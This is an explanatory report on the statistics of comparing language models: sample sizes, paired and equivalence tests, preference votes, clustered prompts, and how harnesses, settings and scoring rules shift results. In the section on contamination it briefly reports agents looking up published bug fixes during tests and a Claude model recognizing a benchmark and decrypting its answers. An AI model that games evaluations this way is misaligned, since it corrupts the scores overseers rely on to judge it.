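The full GSM8K test, with 1,319 questions, provides only about 67% power, although it looks large enough by Singh's count. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because the number needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on question difficulty.

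Testers should measure the disagreement rate for their own pair of models before relying on such a table. In Singh's four GSM8K comparisons between GPTQ and AWQ, the rate was 18% to 29%, far above the 7.7% in the table. A tester who treated the two runs as unrelated samples, instead of pairing the answers question by question, would need 2.3 to 14.7 times as many questions, depending on the benchmark.

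Two models can have equal accuracy and still answer different questions correctly. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 public comparisons, the compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, each model was right on 34 questions that the other got wrong. A company that has built its product around one model's strengths could notice such a change.

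### An overall tie with different strengths

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) claimed that two models were equivalent within a margin of 10 points, which they had registered in advance. They compared Google's Gemma 4 26B, which anyone can download, with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks, most of which required the model to use software tools. Each model attempted three wordings of each task three times, giving 270 pairs of results. Gemma passed 60.0% and GPT-5 59.6%, a difference of +0.4 points with a 90% interval from −4.0 to +5.1, well inside the margin.

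They also reported each of the six difficulty levels separately:

| Level | Gemma 4 | GPT-5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions without tools | 100.0% | 80.0% | +20.0 (+8.9 to +33.3) |
| One tool call | 100.0% | 97.8% | +2.2 (0.0 to +6.7) |
| Two calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24.4 to +6.7) |
| Choosing a next step from a result | 53.3% | 51.1% | +2.2 (−13.3 to +17.8) |
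| Combining several sources | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20.0 to +15.6) |
| Long plans under constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) |

GPT-5 was clearly ahead on the hardest level, though it failed most of those tasks too. The results show equivalence within 10 points only at the level with one tool call. Karmakar and Chatterjee do not claim equivalence at the next three levels, where the intervals were more than 30 points wide with 45 pairs per level.

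Gemma's lead on the easiest level, which comes from a single task, offsets GPT-5's lead on the hardest. GPT-5 failed all nine attempts at that task, an incident summary, mainly because it used technical wording that didn't match the automatic keyword check. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the scoring was not at fault, because smaller models passed the same check. Without that task, the overall difference would move from +0.4 to about −3 points. The interval treats repeated attempts at the same 30 tasks as separate evidence, so it probably understates the uncertainty about other tasks.

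### Different and still equivalent

A difference between two results can be statistically significant and still small enough for them to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language affected models' accuracy on logic puzzles in English and Korean. This compares each model with itself, but the same statistical methods apply to comparing two models. Across 12 models, the English score ranged from 2.7 points below the Korean score to 5.0 points above it, and every model passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

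For three types of puzzle, the researchers could pair the English and Korean versions of each question. Four models showed a statistically significant difference between the languages on these puzzles, before any correction for the number of tests. The differences were at most 4.8 points, which was within the margin. An accurate report would say both that the language probably made some difference to these models and that the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided to treat as important.

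Choi and colleagues took their 10-point margin from the design of their benchmark. They had tuned each difficulty level to within 10 points of a target accuracy, so a smaller gap between scores is within the benchmark's own tolerance. This margin is generous for weak models. One of the 12 scored 14.7% in English, and a score of 5% in Korean would still have been within 10 points. *AgentFloor* has the same problem on its hardest level, where GPT-5 passed 10.2% of attempts and a model that passed none fell outside the margin by only 0.2 points. A margin set as a share of the reference model's score would avoid this.

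### Are margins arbitrary?

Two testers with the same data can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different margins. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) questions whether equivalence should be a matter of testing at all, because the test limits false claims only for the margin the tester chooses, and that margin is often hard to justify.

One answer is to report the smallest margin that the data support, which is the distance from "no difference" to the farther end of the 90% interval. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether eight language models could tell when researchers had altered their internal computations. The models scored 50.07%, where guessing would score 50%, and the data limited any real advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee likewise note that their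 overall result would support any margin of 5.1 points or more.

Readers can then compare that figure with the difference that matters to them. The tester still needs to set a margin in advance to plan the size of the test and to justify the word "equal". Without one, the tester in the running example can report that the data support equivalence only within 13 points.

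## How many prompts and judgments are needed

The number of votes a test needs depends mainly on how small a preference the tester wants to detect. Halving the preference margin quadruples the number of votes, so reliably detecting a true win rate of 60% takes a few hundred votes, and 55% takes about a thousand.

### Votes needed to detect a preference

Suppose judges compare two models on *n* different prompts, and the better model's true win rate is 50% plus a margin *m*. Two conditions determine how large *n* must be.

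1. If the models were equally good, the observed win rate would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. To be significant at the 5% level, a result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.
2. The observed win rate in fact varies around 50% plus *m*, with nearly the same standard error. For 90% of results to pass the threshold, the true win rate must lie 1.28 standard errors beyond it.

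The margin must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, or *m* = 3.24 × 0.5/√*n*. Solving for *n* gives *n* = 2.63/*m*². This is the same formula used for the claim that one model is better, but with higher power. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends it for planning human evaluations. Accepting 80% power instead of 90% saves about a quarter of the votes.

| Preference margin | True win rate | Votes for 90% power | Votes for 80% power |
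|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52% | 6,568 | 4,906 |
| 5 points | 55% | 1,051 | 785 |
| 8 points | 58% | 411 | 307 |
| 10 points | 60% | 263 | 197 |
| 20 points | 70% | 66 | 50 |

These counts exclude ties, which are more common in close comparisons. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with margins of 10 points or less. At the higher rate, getting 1,051 decisive votes requires about 1,330 votes in total. Random mistakes by the judges raise all of these counts.

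### What 80 votes can detect

The same reasoning gives the power of a test when the number of votes is already fixed. This table shows how often a test with 80 decisive votes finds a significant difference.

| True win rate | Power by the normal approximation | Power of an exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 14% | 11% |
| 58% | 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 43% | 37% |
| 69% | 94% | 91% |

The approximation is slightly optimistic because it counts 49 wins out of 80 as significant, while an exact test requires 50. By either calculation, the test will usually miss a true win rate of 60%. Its minimum detectable difference at 80% power is about 16 points, or a true win rate of 66%. Lee recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference next to the win rate so readers can see which differences the test could have found.

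In 2020, before chatbots became popular, Card and colleagues reviewed published language-processing experiments and concluded that the most common design for human rating studies was too small to detect the slight differences between models that researchers often studied.

### How large the margins are in practice

Lee measured the margins between pairs of models in human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench:

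| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 32.1 points | 28.5 points |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 18.7 points |
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Near ties (margin of 10 points or less) | 6 pairs (18%) | 3 pairs (20%) |
| Median margin among near ties | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Votes for 90% power at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

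Most of these comparisons were easy. At Arena's median margin, 26 votes are enough for 90% power. But the Arena figures cover only pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, and Lee thinks clear-cut comparisons tend to collect more votes. A developer comparing two successive versions of one model will probably see a much smaller margin.

Lee writes that margins of up to 10 points require 500 or more judgments, although the formula gives 263 for a margin of exactly 10 points. The 500 figure comes from the median margin among Arena's six near ties, 7.2 points, which requires 506 votes, so it describes a typical near tie rather than the minimum for the group.

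Lee also concludes that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench produce larger margins than open-ended voting. The table doesn't support this, since MT-Bench has the smaller margin at all three percentiles and a slightly higher share of near ties. With only 15 pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

To plan a test, Lee suggests collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in 50 pilot votes implies a full test of about 731 votes. However, the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot is compatible with two equally good models and also with a 20-point margin, which would take only 66 votes to detect. Planning for the smallest margin that would change the decision is safer, and the tester can choose that margin without any data.

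### Concentrating votes on some prompts

Lee proves that when the preference is spread across many types of prompt, a tester can't save many votes by concentrating them on the types that best separate the models. In the worst case, no scheme does substantially better than dividing the votes among the types in proportion to their shares of the prompts.

If a few types account for most of the preference, a two-stage scheme can raise power. The tester collects a few votes on every type, then collects the rest on the types with the largest margins. When Lee tried this by resampling existing votes, it did not raise power on average in the Arena data, and on MT-Bench it raised mean power from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are barely above 5%, the rate at which the test would find a significant difference between equal models.

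The final test in the two-stage scheme uses only votes on the selected prompt types, so a significant result shows a preference on those prompts, not across the whole mix. A model could win on them and still lose overall.

### Questions needed on a scored benchmark

When two models answer the same benchmark questions, hard questions tend to lower both scores and easy ones to raise both. The more closely the two sets of results move together, the less noise there is in the difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this paired design, here with 80% power at the 5% level:

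*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*V* = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' true accuracies, *r* is the correlation between their right and wrong answers, and *V* is the variance of the difference on one question.

In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and the correlation is 0.3. The first two terms of *V* are 0.2275 and 0.2400, and subtracting the third, 0.1402, leaves 0.3273. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05² gives 1,028 questions.

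The disagreement rate gives the same answer. With these figures, the first model alone is right on about 19% of questions and the second alone on about 14%, so they disagree on 33%. A test of 1,028 questions would produce about 340 disagreements, and the better model would win 57.6% of them. The formula for preference votes also requires about 340 votes to detect that win rate with 80% power.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the correlation. Detecting the same 5-point difference would take 1,468 questions if the correlation were zero, but only 294 if it were 0.8. In 40 comparisons among five small open models, Kotawala found that the paired design needed less than half as many questions, at the median, as a design that treated the two models' answers as independent samples.

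Testers without a calculator for paired data may multiply the number of questions from a calculator for unpaired data by 1 − *r* and get half the number they need. Kotawala shows that starting from 736 questions in this example gives 736 × 0.7 = 515, where the correct answer is 1,028. The 736 is too low because it accounts for the noise in only one model's score. A calculation for two independent groups should give about 1,470 per group, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives roughly the right answer. Kotawala attributes the 736 to several widely used tools but does not claim that published evaluations have made this mistake.

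Kotawala also checked the formula on real results by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size for three pairs of models. The difference was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

### New prompts or repeated answers

Testers can collect more data by adding prompts or by repeating the ones they have. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference between two models shows how much each option helps:

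variance = (*Q* + *R*₁/*K* + *R*₂/*K*) / *n*

*n* is the number of questions, and *K* is the number of answers each model gives per question. *Q* measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ measure the randomness in each model's answers. Adding questions shrinks the whole expression, while collecting more answers per question shrinks only the terms divided by *K*.

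Miller illustrates this with a test of 198 questions, assuming that *Q* is 1/9 and that *R*₁ and *R*₂ are both 1/6. The table extends the example:

| Questions | Answers per question from each model | Minimum detectable difference (80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 13 points |
| 198 | 2 | 10 points |
| 198 | 4 | 9 points |
| 198 | 10 | 8 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | 7 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 4 points |

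The second answer to each question helps more than the combined effect of the next eight would suggest, but no number of repeats lowers the figure below about 7 points. Collecting the same number of answers per model (1,980) on new questions lowers it to 4. Repeats are worthwhile mainly when new questions are scarce or expensive to write.

Miller advises against trying to remove this noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In one of Miller's examples, the model then always gets right a true-or-false question it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it would otherwise answer correctly 40% of the time. This turns the randomness within each question into a difference between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

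The same limit applies to preference votes. Suppose the chance that a vote favours model A varies evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. Three votes on each of 80 prompts then provide as much evidence as 144 votes on different prompts, and unlimited votes on each provide as much as 240. Detecting an 8-point margin with 80% power takes 307 votes on different prompts, so no number of votes on these 80 would be enough. If the judges see the same two answers each time, the extra votes also don't reduce the error from randomness in the models' answers.

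With repeated data, the tester should average the results for each prompt and then calculate the standard error across prompts to avoid overstating the data's precision.

Repeated votes still help show where the noise comes from. Lee reports that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench, and attributes this to Arena's more varied prompts. But almost every Arena prompt in the data had only one vote for a given pair of models, so Lee's calculation counts disagreement among voters as variation between prompts. The 1.5 figure therefore overstates the effect of the prompts by an unknown amount.

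### Related prompts

All of these formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or many versions of one problem. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so each additional question adds less information than an independent one would.

The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, where *c* is the number of questions per cluster and *r* is now the correlation between results within a cluster. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same evidence. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for clusters roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score, so the test was about as informative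 as 1,000 independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of grade-school math problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored one small math model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants from each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

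Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. The 100 problems from ten templates therefore gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Clustering reduces the effective sample size less when tasks in the same cluster have less in common. SWE-bench Verified takes its programming tasks from 12 software projects, and which project a task comes from explains only about 3% of the variation in whether a typical system solves it. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

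Qiu's figures are for one model's score. A comparison of two models depends on the correlation between the differences in their results, which can be much smaller because both models may do badly on the same passage. However, even a small correlation matters in large clusters. Kotawala examined two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Without clustering, detecting that difference would take 432 questions. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

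That correction is appropriate if the tester wants to generalize to other subjects, because it treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects in fixed proportions, differences between them are not sampling error. Qiu showed this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems grouped by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of groups varied from one draw to the next, but 99% of the time when Qiu held the mix fixed.

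A test with very few clusters can't reliably estimate its own design effect. With ten templates in Qiu's experiment, intervals that allowed for clustering by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from separate questions and widening the ordinary interval to match raised this to 93%. For SWE-bench, results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to predict the design effect for a typical new one, so testers can often plan from public data. Testers who can choose their questions should use more sources and take fewer questions from each.

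### Intervals for fewer than 100 prompts

Arawjo's simulations confirm that the Wilson interval is safer on small tests than the textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation. In tests of 80 questions with true pass rates from 2% to 98%, nominal 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate 96.0% of the time and textbook intervals 90.1%. The bootstrap redraws the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average varies. Its intervals did little better than the textbook ones, at 90.4%, because a small sample can lack some kinds of results and redrawing can't add them.

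In a paired test, standard confidence intervals can exclude zero on weak evidence when the models disagree on only a few questions. Suppose two models answer the same 80 questions. Model A gets four right that model B gets wrong, and B gets none right that A gets wrong. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval for A's lead of +0.2 to +9.8 percentage points. This interval excludes zero, as does a standard bootstrap interval. But if two equally good models disagreed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

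For paired right-or-wrong results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary win for each model before calculating the difference and its standard error. In this example it runs from −0.9 to +10.6 points and correctly leaves the question open. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the normal approximation and the bootstrap performed badly on small paired tests, but recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both accuracies and the correlation between them. Arawjo compared all three on simulated data and on samples from real benchmark results. The table shows how often their nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference:

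| Method | Simulated, 15 questions | Simulated, 80 questions | Real, 15 questions | Real, 80 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 62.9% | 87.2% | 83.0% | 94.9% |
| Bayesian paired method | 98.6% | 96.4% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% |

The simulations deliberately include extreme cases, such as models that pass almost every question, so the bootstrap does worse in them than on real results. With 80 ordinary questions it is nearly accurate, so Arawjo's advice never to use it below 100 is cautious. But the alternatives take no extra effort, and a tester can't rule out lopsided results beforehand. Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price to the Bayesian method because it is faster and did slightly better in the worst simulated case, where its intervals contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method.

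To compute p-values on the same data, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is less conservative than the exact test because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the 4–0 split, it gives a p-value of 0.06 instead of 0.13.

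## Choosing prompts and running both models on equal terms

Sample-size formulas assume that the prompts are drawn at random from the uses the claim covers, and that the test conditions favor neither model. The tester therefore has to define those uses first. A company choosing a model for its help desk can define them as all customer requests from the past three months, and draw prompts at random from its log of those requests. A developer who wants to claim that one model is better in general has no such log and must choose a mix of subjects, languages and kinds of task.

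### The mix of subjects

Tests with the same purpose can cover very different mixes of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) merged 54 benchmarks into BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions, and used a model to label each question by subject and skill. Humanities and social science made up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena's prompts but more than half of both MMLU and MixEval, although testers use all three to measure general ability. A Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology and mathematics, so a gap between a model's English and Korean scores may come from the subjects rather than the language.

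The researchers then tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 33,000 English questions. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs, one model won on science and the other won on art and sports. Some of those reversals are probably chance, because some pairs had nearly equal overall scores. The researchers also drew sets of 1,000 questions under four sampling schemes, 100 times each, and the average model's accuracy differed by 3.4 points between schemes. Qwen3-30B ranked first on a set built for a legal chatbot, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general set.

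The usual remedy is to divide the population into categories, or strata, and draw prompts at random within each. If a category makes up a share *w* of real requests, and model A wins a share *p* of the *n* decisive judgments in it, then summing over the categories gives:

overall win rate = Σ *wp*

variance = Σ *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

In the earlier example, one in ten of the company's requests is technical. Weighting the results from 500 technical prompts and 500 others to match that mix corrects A's win rate from 55% to 47%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Drawing 100 technical prompts and 900 others would give the same estimate with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the 1,000 weighted judgments are only about as precise as 600 drawn in the right mix. Weighting also can't correct for a category that has no prompts. Reporting the win rate for each category lets readers apply their own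 weights.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a check in which the tester redraws the questions 100 times and measures how well the resulting rankings agree. The check detects a test that is too small but not one that is unrepresentative, because every redraw comes from the same source.

### Prompts that favor one model

Testers often choose prompts from whichever public benchmark is at hand, but a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its content. In BenchHub, 65.1% of the English questions fell outside their benchmarks' stated subjects.

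Choosing prompts after seeing the results makes a false win more likely. If two equally good models answer prompts in ten categories, model A has a 22% chance of a significant lead in at least one, and a tester who is free to report any category can present that lead as a win. Fixing the suite in advance, as CAISI did before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, removes this freedom.

Benchmark designers also filter for tasks that separate models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that tasks with a pass rate near 50% carry the most information about ability, and that a subset of them can preserve agents' ranking but not their scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, only A was right on 43, only B was right on 37, and the models agreed on the other 920. Dropping 500 questions that both models got right would double A's lead from 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points without adding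 evidence that A is better.

Testing only on tasks that one model has already failed gives the other model an unfair advantage. Suppose models A and B each have a 70% chance of solving any task, and the tester keeps only the tasks that B failed. In the recorded answers, A solves about 70% of these tasks and B solves none, but B would also solve about 70% if it tried again. A collection of the current model's known failures has this bias unless the tester reruns both models. Even then, it will contain too many of the kinds of tasks that the current model tends to fail.

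Removing tasks can also favor one model. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, dropped eight tasks from version 4.0. The latest models always solved two of them and refused two others. Of the remaining four, two had public solutions and two had quality or compatibility faults. Dropping refused tasks helps whichever model refuses more often.

A model may also have seen the answers to public questions in training. If only one model has, its lead may come from memory, and if both have, their scores bunch near the top and a real difference looks smaller. Agents with internet access can also find answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, caught agents looking up the published fix for a bug or copying it from the project's history. In March 2026 Anthropic described cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a web-search test, then found and decrypted its answers,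 according to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Anthropic Engineering Blog*.

Private questions reduce both risks. In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score, five of the nine tests are private and carry 60% of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. But outsiders can't inspect private questions, which was one of the objections to CAISI's test.

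Near-duplicate prompts add less information than the same number of distinct prompts, as Qiu's templates showed. They also undermine a held-out set if copies fall on both sides of the split, because tuning a model's settings on one copy in effect tunes them on the other. *Harness-Bench* (2026) avoids this by keeping all tasks that share a grading template on the same side.

### The wording of prompts

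A fair comparison requires giving both models identical wording, but this does not guarantee fairness, since the wording may suit one of them better. *MemToC* (2026) measured how often small models keep a correct answer from memory when a tool returns a wrong one. Across three wordings of the questions, each model's rate varied by 7 to 15 points, which matched or exceeded most of the differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked first with the original wording and last with one of the paraphrases.

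*FormInv* (2026) found similar reversals on mathematics problems. GPT-4o tied for first of nine models when the paraphrase changed the order of a comparison, but came seventh when the paraphrase spelled out a definition. The smallest groups of paraphrases had only 24 and 26 items, so *FormInv* treats the reversals as a rough signal.

Other tasks are less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would protect first in 262 situations, such as a dog and a watercolor both out in the rain, and found no reliable shift when it reworded the questions. A tester can't know beforehand which kind of task they have, but writing several versions of each prompt and averaging the results for each prompt limits the effect of any one wording.

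### Settings to match or disclose

The table lists what a tester should keep the same for both models or disclose if it differs. Agent software, also called a harness or scaffold, is the program that gives a model its tools and controls when the model stops.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and dates of the runs |
| Reasoning effort | Level for each model, including any default |
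| Token budget | Limits on context, output and steps, and how many answers hit them |
| Tools and agent software | Name, version, tools, and limits on time, memory and internet access |
| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings |
| Attempts | Number per prompt, and whether the score is their average or their best |
| Serving provider | Company or inference software, hardware and numerical precision |

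Running both models on their default settings does not put them on equal terms. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about a cyberattack and writes a rule to detect it. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which reasons before answering only if the user turns reasoning on, scored 0.39 out of 1 with reasoning off and 0.52 with it on.

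The same benchmark stops an agent after 70 messages and gives an unfinished task no credit, even for stages it had already passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it finished them all, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The top-ranked model was Kimi K3 with a limit of 70 messages and GLM-5.3-flash with a limit of 300.

GLM-5.3-flash's first place depends on how its tasks were rerun. Garg and colleagues kept the finished tasks from a run with a lower message limit and repeated only the two that had hit the limit. This probably raises the model's score, because unfinished tasks get a second chance but badly finished ones do not. A complete run at 300 messages scored 0.70 instead of 0.74, which would have put the model third. Garg and colleagues therefore treat the leading models as tied for first.

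The same open-weight model can also behave differently depending on who serves it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes differences between hosting companies in context length, speed and error handling, as well as changes over time. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that switching the inference software, which runs the model, often changed accuracy by several points. The models' ranking stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark, largely because the models were far apart, so the choice of software matters most in close comparisons. Alternating the two models' runs, instead of testing A one week and B the next, prevents a change at the provider from looking like a difference between models.

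### Gains on 30-question mathematics contests

Small benchmarks make all these effects harder to separate from real differences. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested small reasoning models whose developers had reported large gains on mathematics contests. One contest, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The researchers ran each model on it ten times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random part of text generation. For R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model from DeepSeek, and nine models built on it, the standard deviation of the scores across runs was 3 to 8 points.

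Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Low limits on output length cut off answers before the model had reached a solution.

The table shows some of the retested scores, with the standard deviation between runs. The last three models are versions of R1-Distill that their developers trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

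| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. In the retest, Open-RS1 gained 0.2 points on AIME 2024. With ten runs of each model, the 95% interval extends about five points either way, so the retest rules out a gain of 10 points on these questions.

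DeepScaleR kept a clear gain on both contests. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to the newer contest, AIME 2025, and take this as a sign of overfitting to the older one. That seems too harsh, since FastCuRL still led by 4.7 points on AIME 2025, with a standard error of about 2 points from variation between runs. Thirty questions are too few to show whether the lead would extend to other questions.

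Some other claims held up well. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

### Noise in agent benchmarks

Agents work through many steps, so a small difference early in a run can lead to a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two agent programs and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results varied even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable.

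The noise in a score depends on how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, which leaves about 37%, or 187 of the 500 tasks, with mixed results. If each of those 187 tasks were a coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be √(187 × 0.25)/500, or 1.4 points, close to the 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. With the same share of mixed results, the score on a 50-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

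Some agents have far fewer borderline tasks than others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), the mid-range model GLM-5.1 had mixed results across five runs on 16 of 32 coding scenarios. Repeating part of the test for both models shows how much their results vary between runs.

Noise of this size mostly affects close comparisons. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each on program optimization tasks. The first, second and last places never changed, but Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which were less than a point apart on average, swapped third and fourth place.

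A comparison on one task needs many more repeats. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by its AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six pairings of a model and an agent program 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

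When one study compared two agent programs on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker program came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The study approximates the number of runs needed as 16 × SD²/gap², which gives 39 to 113 runs of each program for the observed gaps. Switching to a larger model raised the average AUC by 0.0091, or seven standard errors, but a tester who ran each model once would still have seen the smaller one win 28% of the time.

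The computers that host the test can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources to find limits that would not affect the scores, and chose a limit of eight hours per task. They also number each release so that users can tell whether to rerun their models, only regrade the answers, or keep their results.

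### When the agent software decides the result

Two models can score about the same with one agent program and very differently with another. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Mistral's Devstral 2 scored 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% with R2E-Gym, the program DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. With a simpler program, nano-agent, Devstral 2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4%. A tester who used only R2E-Gym could have reported that the models were equal and missed the 32-point gap with nano-agent.

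The choice of agent software affects model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) scored how closely rankings agreed across different agent programs, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, although the second estimate is very uncertain. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order with three different set-ups.

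*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking rules. One of them, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first when a reviewer step checked its work (93.6%) and last when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The exact ranks are uncertain because the intervals of neighboring models overlap, but the drop in qwen3.8-flash-next's score was significant.

### The scoring rule

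Scoring can change the result after both models have finished. To mark a mathematics answer, a program first uses a filter to find the final number in the model's text. When Singh changed this filter for one model on GSM8K, the model's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with no change in its output. The two filters gave different marks on at least a third of the questions. This was a small exploratory check, but a strict filter could easily make a model with an unusual answer format lose to a weaker one. Testers should read a sample of the answers marked wrong for each model and report how often the filter found no answer.

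Garg and colleagues found that the scoring rule affected whether open-weight or closed models looked stronger at two stages of the cyberattack benchmark. They replaced the benchmark's stage scores with metrics that grade what the agent submits. The table gives the median for 19 open-weight and seven closed models.

| Stage | Scoring | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying attack techniques | Original | 0.63 | 0.43 |
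| Identifying attack techniques | New | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Querying the data | Original | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Querying the data | New | 0.84 | 0.96 |

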